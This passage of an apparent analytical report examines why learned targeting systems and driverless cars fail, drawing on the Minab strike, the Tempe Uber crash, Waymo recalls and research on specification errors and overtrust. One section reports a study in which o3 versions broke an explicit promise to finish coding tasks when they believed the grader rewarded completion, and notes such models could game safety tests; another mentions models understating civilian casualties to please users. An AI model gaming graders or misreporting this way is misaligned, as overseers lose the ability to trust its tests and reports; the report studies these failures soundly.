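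That is a large improvement in how often drones hit, but it doesn't measure how often they hit the wrong thing. The remaining 20 to 30 percent could include broken motors, lost targets, and software that jumped from one vehicle to another. Only the last two would be failures of recognition or tracking. If the pilot chose a civilian car and the tracker followed it perfectly, the attack could still count as a success. Sorting these cases would require the drone's video and logs, which explosions usually destroy unless the drone has already transmitted them.

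Individual reports from Ukraine are also hard to classify by cause. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Altius attack drones, made by the American company Anduril, had crashed and missed their targets there, and that Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024. A faulty program, a requirement that underestimated Russian jamming or a mechanical weakness could each explain this. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike. The developer has relevant experience, but this opinion does not identify a failure of any particular drone.

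The US Navy's drone boats have had several well-documented accidents, but none is known to have involved target recognition. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat had stalled during a test off California the month before, and that a second had then hit its side, flown over its deck and landed in the water. Weeks before that test, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea. The captain was rescued and declined medical treatment. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' systems and autonomy software supplied by other companies.

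As with the IFF fault on the Gettysburg, the correct code depends on what the suppliers had agreed about exchanging data, so it stays "undecided". "Human error" does not justify an overtrust code either, because Reuters did not report that anyone had accepted a wrong output. These accidents are good evidence that joining software from several suppliers is hazardous, but almost no evidence about learned systems, because any computer-controlled vessel could have had them.

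### Missing records

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to better evidence. According to a CNN article carried by Egypt Independent, lawmakers said that the officer investigating Minab submitted an initial report in April 2026 and that Central Command had held it since. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October. The dead, however, are unusually well documented. Airwars matched names from Iranian officials against independent sources and grouped siblings and parents together, so outsiders know far more about who died at the school than about why the military attacked it.

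Public registers of AI incidents do not fill the gap, because they draw on the same press reports and can disagree about what those reports established. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an AI-generated entry, states that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack on the school. The AI Incident Database's entry on the same strike describes the system as "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated. The second entry is more accurate, because no published investigation has established that AI failed in the strike. A count based on the OECD register would still include the strike as an AI failure, and a count that combined both registers might include it twice.

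*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how an enemy might corrupt a model's training data or how a model might understate civilian casualties to please its users. They state that researchers observed these technical failures in experiments. The list is therefore a guide to what investigators should look for in a real strike, but it is no substitute for records of actual failures.

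Even a complete list of mistakes would not give a failure rate without a count of how often forces used the systems. Minab was one known mistake among more than 1,000 targets on the first day, or less than 0.1 percent. If nine similar mistakes went unreported, the rate would approach 1 percent. Neither would be an error rate for Maven, because nobody outside the military knows how many of those targets it helped to select, and the military may not know either. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* raises the possibility that the United States does not record whether it used AI in individual strikes.

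Without such a record, it is hard to determine whether AI caused the error in even a single strike. Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI was the source of the error in a strike on 2 February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Airwars reports that a spokesperson referred to a comprehensive internal investigation. To answer the question from evidence, an investigator would need to know which software proposed or checked the target, what it displayed, and what the person who approved the strike did with that information.

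## Failure records of driverless cars

Driverless cars have a much larger public record of failures than learned weapons do. Both combine models trained on data with ordinary code, but driverless cars fail on public streets in front of witnesses. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week, according to Brady (2025). US manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes their filings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates some crashes in as much detail as Fogarty investigated the Vincennes incident.

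### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

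| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | No reaction |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | No reaction |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | No reaction |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The software recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
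| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | An alert sounded and the software planned to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | | The operator turned the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path by assigning it a class and then a likely goal. It expected a vehicle to continue along its lane and treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so each change erased its record of the woman walking across the road. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

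Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not merely to soften the impact.

### What each fault contributed

When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g, about 9 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance was 19.3² / (2 × 9), or about 21 metres. Full braking at that moment would have stopped the car, or nearly stopped it, before it reached the woman.

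Uber's software, however, could brake at no more than 0.71 g and had to build up to that over 1.4 seconds. Without the delay, a car braking within those limits would still have hit her, at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The delay therefore mattered less than the late recognition and weak braking.

| Change | Probable result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No delay, but the same limits on braking | Impact at 30 to 35 mph | Calculation from NTSB's data |
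| Full braking as soon as the software recognised the emergency | A stop, or a very slow impact | Calculation from NTSB's data |
| Volvo's own emergency braking left on | No collision in 17 of 20 variations, under 10 mph in the rest | Volvo's simulation |
| Uber's software of September 2018 | Braking more than four seconds earlier, no collision | Uber's simulation |
| An attentive operator | Two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid or soften the crash | NTSB's analysis |

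Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo had an interest in a good result and assumed perfect sensors when it simulated the crash, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the crash with a dummy, and a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. Uber's simulation is harder to interpret because any of three changes in its new software could have made the difference. The new software allowed for people crossing anywhere, kept an object's history when its class changed and braked differently.

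### Coding Tempe

The car recorded no sensor or system failures, and the NTSB found that the software braked as Uber had designed it to, so there is no evidence of a coding bug. The missing goal for pedestrians, the discarded history and the braking rules were all specification errors. Uber had good reason to know that the missing goal was wrong for the conditions, because it trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

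The changing classifications are harder to categorise as a type of failure. They probably came from a learned model, but the NTSB does not explain how the classifier worked. It attributes the failure to recognise the woman partly to the absence of a crosswalk, which suggests a rule, and partly to the general difficulty of identifying objects, which suggests the limits of a model.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. Uber banned phone use, so it could also be misconduct, but on the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, which hardly anyone could do in a moving car without relying on the automation. The overtrust code applies because she had a clear view, enough time and full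 authority to brake.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing to it. The specification errors are more convincing as the immediate cause, with overtrust as a contributing factor. The car was in the equivalent of a weapon's automatic mode, and its failure to brake led directly to the collision, while the operator's inattention removed the last chance to prevent it.

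Uber was also wrong to rely on the operator. The NTSB concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for failures. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the video, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's taxis have no driver, so their faults are easier to separate from operator error. The company owns the cars, and in a recall it usually updates their software or restricts where they go. Its filings describe what the cars did, but not why. In five of them, from 2024 to July 2026, the space for the cause is blank or contains only "NR". None of the available descriptions identifies which parts of the software were learned, so the classifications below are inferences from the cars' behaviour and the repairs.

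| Recall | What the cars did | Best classification |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit gates and chains | Undecided |
| December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus was still stopped | Probably specification error |
| May 2026 | Slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop | Probably specification error |
| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Specification error, learned behaviour or both |
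| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Undecided |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Probably specification error |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why some of its cars did not stay stopped for school buses. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

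The rule against blocking buses had not caused this problem before. The requirement apparently did not give staying stopped priority over clearing the way, and Waymo's repair added that priority. If the written design already included it, the fault was a coding bug instead. The new prediction method may also have misjudged what the buses would do next, which could be a fault in learned behaviour, but Waymo did not say whether the predictions were wrong.

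The flood recall followed a single event. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty taxi on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Because the car detected the danger, its failure to stop suggests that its rules didn't require it to, although a bug between detection and braking could have produced the same behavior.

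The gates recall followed 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024, none with injuries, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo recalls over 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. The failure cannot be classified from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, which does not specify whether the cars failed to see the chains or saw them and misjudged them. For an earlier recall, over collisions with poles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* lists both the software and the map as affected components. A mistake in the map would be a data error rather than a fault in code or in a learned model.

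### Closed freeways

The construction-zone failures continued after a repair. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the problem to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

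That "and/or" joins two different kinds of failure. If a car recognises the cones but drives between them to avoid something else, its priorities are wrong, which is a specification error if people set them. If it does not recognise the construction zone, the fault may be in its learned behaviour. The requirement to recognise such zones is sound and all the code may work, but the model has not learned what this particular zone looks like. Waymo's update addressed both possibilities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. All of Waymo's driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

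But there were eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California barred the cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but at the end of November it still had no permanent fix.

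A repair that leaves similar failures behind is evidence against a simple coding bug like the one at Dhahran, where correcting the clock arithmetic would have removed the whole problem. Errors in learned recognition would explain the remaining failures better, because closures vary widely and a model can improve on one layout while missing another. An incomplete list of rules would also explain them. Waymo has published too little to show which explanation is right, and comparing incidents before and after June would require the number of freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

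The other November recall concerned officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision involving a car that had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. If the software then dropped the instruction, the mistake resembles Uber's decision to discard a pedestrian's history, and a requirement to remember the last instruction would have covered it.

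### Ordinary bugs around learned models

Recall filings contain too little detail to show how common coding bugs are in driving software, but researchers can read the code of open-source programs. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia et al., 2020) examined 16,851 recorded changes to two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and identified 499 bugs. The causes included wrong calculations, missing checks and incorrect settings, which also occur in software that uses no machine learning.

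Such bugs persist because a learned model is only one part of a driving system. Ordinary code must prepare the sensor data, pass the model's output to the software that plans the route, and turn the plan into steering and braking. Even if the model identifies a cyclist correctly, the next program could convert the distance wrongly, much as Patriot's software converted time wrongly.

The study counts faults that developers repaired by changing code, so it does not show that coding bugs cause most failures of driverless cars. It could leave out a model that misses cyclists, for example, because developers might correct it by retraining it on new pictures. Many of the counted bugs may also never have endangered anyone. The fatal crash in Tempe, by contrast, involved no known bug. It was an example of unsafe behaviour without a malfunction, for which car makers have a separate international standard,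 ISO 21448.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

People on the road do not normally try to deceive a driverless car. Waymo's cars failed to detect or respond to some construction cones, even though crews put out bright cones so that drivers will notice them. An enemy hides its vehicles and sets out decoys, so recognition failures will probably be more common in weapons than they have been on the road.

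Road fleets also get far more experience in real conditions than automated weapons do. Waymo received the 12 school-bus citations over about seven weeks, in which its cars would have driven roughly 14 million miles, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. Violations that nobody caught aren't counted, but a test of a few thousand miles would probably still have found none. In peacetime, armed forces can't rehearse engagements with a real enemy on anything close to that scale.

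Waymo can repair its cars without recalling them to a workshop, but it took eight weeks from the first known school-bus failure to finish updating the fleet, far longer than the Army's late Patriot correction took to reach Dhahran. Waymo's bigger advantage is that it can stop using its cars where they are unsafe, whereas a Patriot battery can't stop defending against missiles that are already on their way. Waymo restricted driving near possible floods on the day of the April incident, and it could abandon freeways altogether.

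A driverless car cannot repeat the operator's mistake at Tempe, but people still decide when the car is safe enough to use. Waymo's managers returned the cars to freeways on 25 June 2026, after the construction-zone update had begun, and 11 more incidents followed in October and November. The managers had weeks to examine the repair, while a Patriot crew has seconds to make a decision. Waymo has not published what its tests had shown, so outsiders cannot tell whether the managers trusted the repair too much.

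Regulators can also rely too readily on a company's account of a repair. NHTSA did challenge Waymo's flood filing, telling the company to submit an amended version because it had not supplied a remedy. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the previous year's school-bus update had worked. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

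## Why learning changes the mix of failures

Waymo's filings rarely make clear whether a car was following a rule that people had written or doing something a model had learned. For a learned system, no document gives the right output for every input, so the system can make a fatal mistake even when every line of its code works. This makes coding bugs harder to distinguish from specification errors, and it may also change which kind of failure is most common.

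### What becomes of the specification

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe machine learning as replacing detailed software specifications with representative sets of data. They concentrate on supervised learning, or training on labelled examples. For a learned version of the airbase gun, each of the *n* examples has an input *x* (a track's speed, height and heading) and a label *y* ("rocket", "jet" or "bird"). Training looks for a function *h* with a low average loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels:

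(1/*n*) × [loss(*h*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + loss(*h*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

With machine learning, engineers specify what they want from the gun through the examples, the labels, the loss formula and a stated range of conditions, such as clear weather within ten kilometres. Any of these can be wrong, and the formula does not cover tracks that nobody recorded.

Labels are less reliable than they seem. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, point out that nobody can fully define even "pedestrian". They cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and matched their own earlier labels only 81 percent of the time on average. Military categories can be harder to apply, since a labeller may have to decide whether a lorry under a tarpaulin is a military vehicle.

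The loss function determines how heavily each kind of mistake counts in training. Suppose engineers train a model on 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles and count every mistake equally. A model that labels everything "friendly" would be right 99.98 percent of the time but miss every missile. If they instead treat a missed missile as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the model does best by calling a track a missile whenever the probability that it is one exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. About 99 out of 100 tracks just above that threshold would be friendly. By choosing 99, the engineers also decide how readily the model will label friendly aircraft as missiles, perhaps without realising it.

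The range of conditions matters because every specification rests on assumptions about the world. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) gives a standard way to write this:

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

If the assumptions *D* hold and the machine meets its specification *S*, the requirement *R* is satisfied. The original gun's *S* was to fire at anything faster than 200 metres per second, and its *R* was to stop rockets without hitting friendly aircraft. It shot down the jet because *D*, the assumption that only rockets fly that fast near the base, was false. With a learned gun, *D* includes the assumption that future tracks will resemble the recorded ones, which engineers can easily rely on without writing down.

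Safety requirements for learned systems also come from regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unstated expectations. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls the difficulty of turning these into testable requirements a "specification bottleneck". *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) says that some developers now use the test itself as the specification, with a trusted set of examples, a scoring guide and a pass mark. That makes verification easy, but the specification covers only the situations someone thought to include.

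The three codes still work for learned systems if investigators look at where the fault entered:

| What went wrong | Code |
|---|---|
| The program that trains or runs the model contains a mistake | Implementation defect |
| Labellers broke sound labelling instructions | Implementation defect |
| The model failed a sound test, and someone fielded it anyway | Implementation defect, plus a management failure |
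| The model passed, but the examples, instructions, loss or stated conditions did not suit the real use | Specification error |
| The model made a mistake within an error rate that commanders knowingly accepted | Policy, outside the three kinds |

### New conditions

Distribution shift is the most familiar way for a model to pass its tests and then fail. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, measured it with simulated aerial images of a city. They trained a detector to find pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction, using 1,000 images without weather effects. They then tested it on new clear images and on three sets that mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves.

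| Test images | Share of detections that were right (precision) | Share of objects found (recall) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Mixed weather, set 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Mixed weather, set 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Mixed weather, set 3 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall. On the second set, the same code that had worked on the clear images missed about six out of seven objects, and about five out of six of its detections were wrong.

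Detectors trained on one kind of bad weather scored much better on the first set, at 0.55 to 0.57, possibly because their training images also contained low levels of the other effects. But none scored above 0.32 on the second set. The images were artificial and the training sets small, so these scores do not predict how much a fielded system's performance would drop. However, Maven's reported trouble with tanks in snow was the same type of failure.

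Weather changes what the inputs look like. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also describes a label shift, in which the mix of objects changes but each kind looks the same as before. Patriot was not a learned system, but it had much the same problem in the crowded skies of 2003. In a concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. If an enemy captured a fleet of friendly drones, a radar track that used to mean "friendly" could now mean "hostile".

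A unit in combat may not notice the decline, because nobody is labeling each target and counting the mistakes. Engineers can try to estimate accuracy from the model's own outputs, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that one common family of such methods tends to overestimate how well radar detectors perform after a shift. The paper proposes a more reliable estimate, which compares the outputs with the mix of labels in the training data.

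### Models that pass the same test

Even with the right data, training can produce many different models that do equally well on a test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers that set its starting point. On ordinary test images, the 50 models averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary images barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

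They found something similar in a medical system that looks for eye disease caused by diabetes. Ten versions, again differing only in their random starting points, performed similarly on photographs from the types of camera used in training, but their accuracy varied noticeably more on photographs from a new type.

Identically trained models can fail in different ways, which distribution shift alone would not explain. This variation is literally a specification error, because nothing in the data, the loss or the test determined which model the engineers got. D'Amour and colleagues call it underspecification.

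Machine learning also complicates repairs. Programmers could correct Patriot's clock arithmetic without changing the rest of the program, but retraining a model to recognise low-flying jets could also change how it classifies helicopters. A test without damaged or unfamiliar images might not reveal that change.

Better models reduce the problem but may not remove it. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical predictions, models with more capacity disagreed less when the extra capacity also made them more accurate. However, D'Amour and colleagues still found much more variation on pixelated images than on ordinary ones in a larger classifier trained on far more data. In the 2025 study, combining several models and declining to answer when they disagreed also helped, but a weapon that declines to answer during a missile attack may fail to stop the missile.

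### Inputs that someone made to deceive

An enemy can look for conditions in which a model fails. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports that, in real-world tests, printed patterns sharply reduced an aerial detector's confidence that a vehicle was present. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports that deceptive inputs can cause false alarms as well as missed targets in radar images.

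Neither experiment involved a fielded weapon, but the danger is well known, so such a failure would usually be at least partly a specification error, as with an ordinary decoy. A person might well notice something odd in the original picture, but would not if they saw only the model's label.

### Training that rewards the wrong thing

Some models learn by reinforcement, in which an automated grader scores what the model does and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may then learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which usually looks the same as doing what its developers want.

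In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart in language models. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They further trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

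A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training. A model like this could do well on a safety test simply because the test resembles a grader.

This evidence concerns language models on coding tasks, not weapons. A detector trained on labelled pictures has no beliefs about a grader, although it can learn the wrong cue. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. Decision-support systems that use language models are closer to the models studied. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical one that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easier to confirm.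 That would be a specification error, since the score would not measure what commanders wanted.

### Specification errors as the main danger

Each of these mechanisms can make working code produce a wrong output, which is the best argument that specification errors will dominate. Learning replaces much of the programming and leaves people with the harder job of deciding what the system should do and in which conditions. Missing or inadequate requirements already outnumbered coding errors in two of the three counts of conventional failures. Developers have made matters worse by widely abandoning traditional requirements engineering for machine learning, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026).

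War makes this harder because the enemy chooses many of the conditions. Even on public roads, where there is no enemy, Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after a repair.

Some variety in the training images helped Ngu and colleagues' detectors considerably, but an army may struggle to collect enough data to solve much of this problem. A company with a large fleet can collect unusual cases every day, whereas an army gets few examples of real combat until a war starts, and by then the enemy may have changed tactics.

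A better objection is that the forecast is partly true by definition. Anyone who classifies every mistake by a learned model as a specification error will find that specification errors dominate. A requirement to "recognise jets" gives a tester no conditions or pass mark, and nobody can build a model that never misses one. This weakens a critic's case for treating a missed jet as an implementation defect like any other. It is more useful to ask what would have prevented the failure. If engineers would have needed different training examples, a different loss function or narrower limits on use, correcting the code would not have helped.

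### Overtrust as the main danger

Others would expect overtrust to dominate because learned systems can be both reliable and hard to understand. People monitor reliable machines less carefully. A Patriot operator could look up how fast a supposed missile was flying, but a learned classifier may give its operator nothing to check except a confidence score.

A new software experiment suggests that supervision can fail badly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise an AI agent that wrote short Python programs. The instructions warned participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and some programs contained a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

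A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. Feedback seemed to help more. Participants caught 28 percent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent after seeing their results. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, but skill at Python did.

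In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's answers to hard questions adopted most of the wrong ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that even experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its tests. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that officers who repeatedly defer to a system may lose the skill to judge a target without it.

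The Center for Naval Analyses wrote in a 2019 report, quoted by Brookings, that the operator in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown approved Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". This conflicts with Hawley's account, in which nobody knowingly approved a launch.

The forecast has two weaknesses. Like the cadet experiments, these studies put nobody in danger, so they are a poor guide to how often air defence crews would accept a wrong output. Faster weapons may also leave people too little time to reject a wrong output, and failures would then increase without counting as overtrust.

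### Bugs in the ordinary code

A learned model still needs ordinary programs to feed it data and act on its outputs. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware, the two open-source driving systems that Garcia and colleagues had studied earlier. Many of the fixes were mundane. About 24 percent of the changes corrected how one piece of code called another, and 18 percent corrected an "if" condition. In a separate grouping by purpose, about 14 percent corrected how data moved through the system and 7 percent corrected settings. In one case, the program detected that its perception data was out of date but then cleared the wrong set of signals.

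Drone software has similar problems. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) summarises two studies of PX4 and ArduPilot, open-source autopilots for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. One examined 277 firmware bugs. The other found that 168 of the 569 bugs it collected were specific to uncrewed aircraft.

Learning can also hide a bug. Suppose the programmer of the airbase gun again forgets to convert feet per second to metres per second, but a learned model now uses the speeds. If the same mistake affects both the training data and the live radar, the model will learn from the larger numbers and work well. If somebody later corrects the live radar code without retraining the model, it will receive speeds less than a third as high as those it was trained on, and may mistake a rocket for a bird. Patriot's half-corrected time conversion at Dhahran was probably a similar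 mistake.

Bugs will therefore persist, but it is much harder to argue that they will be the main cause of failures. Like Garcia and colleagues, Chen and colleagues counted code repairs rather than accidents, and about 4 percent of the changes only corrected documentation or comments.

### How machine errors and human acceptance multiply

A simple calculation shows that more than one of these seemingly conflicting forecasts can be right. It assumes 41,000 friendly tracks, the number of coalition flights in a month of the 2003 war. It uses invented rates of one false alarm per 100,000 tracks from coding faults and one per 5,000 from specification errors. It also assumes that crews accept 20 percent of false alarms, even though they have the time and information to reject them.

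Coding faults then produce 0.41 false alarms on average and specification errors 8.2, for a total of 8.61. Accepting 20 percent of these leads to about 1.72 wrongful engagements. In general, the expected number is

*N* × (*c* + *s*) × *a*

where *N* is the number of friendly tracks, *c* and *s* are the false-alarm rates from coding faults and specification errors, and *a* is the share that crews accept.

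| Change | False alarms | Share accepted | Wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.61 | 20% | 1.72 |
| Remove every coding fault | 8.20 | 20% | 1.64 |
| Halve specification errors | 4.51 | 20% | 0.90 |
| Halve acceptance | 8.61 | 10% | 0.86 |
| Halve both | 4.51 | 10% | 0.45 |

Halving acceptance does slightly better than halving specification errors because it also catches false alarms from coding faults.

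Now suppose an investigator wants to divide the blame. Removing all specification errors would prevent 95 percent of the wrongful engagements, and removing all coding faults would prevent the other 5 percent. A crew that rejected every false alarm would also prevent 100 percent. These shares add up to 200 percent because every wrongful engagement requires both a machine error and a person who accepts it. Two investigators could therefore agree on all the facts, yet one could blame specifications for 95 percent of the wrongful engagements and the other could blame crews for all of them.

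The calculation assumes that crews are equally likely to accept any false alarm. But coding faults may produce absurd tracks that crews can easily reject, while a jet that flies like a missile is more convincing. If crews accepted 5 percent of the false alarms from coding faults and 30 percent of those from specification errors, there would be about 2.5 wrongful engagements, nearly all from specification errors.

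Acceptance may also change when the machine improves. After engineers halve the specification errors, crews will see about half as many false alarms and may become more trusting. If acceptance rose from 20 to 38 percent, the improvement would disappear.

Making crews more suspicious can also lead them to reject real alarms. Patriot engaged nine real missiles in that month of 2003. If general distrust made crews reject just 5 percent more of the real alarms, they would let through about 0.45 additional missiles while avoiding 0.86 wrongful engagements. Crews need to get better at telling false alarms from real ones, which is harder than approving fewer engagements.

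### Without the human check

If the weapon fires on every alarm, *a* becomes 1 and the expected number of wrongful engagements rises from 1.72 to 8.61. Halving specification errors then prevents five times as many wrongful engagements (4.1 instead of 0.82). The shares of blame also add up to 100 percent again, with 95 percent for specification errors and 5 percent for coding faults.

For the weapon without a human check to match the record of the weapon with one, engineers would have to reduce specification errors from one per 5,000 tracks to about one per 31,000. Removing the check would matter far less if the crew had been accepting 80 percent of false alarms instead of 20 percent, because the total would rise only from 6.9 to 8.6.

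Whoever approves the use of automatic mode can still trust test results too much. At these error rates, a trial with 5,000 friendly tracks would have about a 35 percent chance of producing no false alarms.

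## Engineering standards for code and specifications

Trials can easily miss a rare fault, so engineers also want evidence of how developers designed, wrote and checked a system. Engineering standards list the checks to make and the records to keep. The main American standard for weapons and the main standard for aircraft software give little guidance on components built with machine learning.

### Testing effort in proportion to danger

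The US armed forces use the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the current version as Change 1 of September 2023, which dealt with harm to civilians. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition, 882F, might follow. The Department of the Air Force was still citing 882E in May 2026, in its *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026).

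For hardware, engineers estimate how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. Developers usually write software for one application and have no record of past failures from which to estimate likelihood, so the standard instead combines the severity of an accident with how much control the software has. The table shows the minimum work for software whose failure could kill someone or cost at least $10 million.

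| Software's control over the hazard | Criticality index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can safely step in | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | The same |
| Redundant: a person must complete the command, and there are independent backups | 2 | The same, without the analysis of code |
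| Influential: informs decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| No safety impact | 5 | None |

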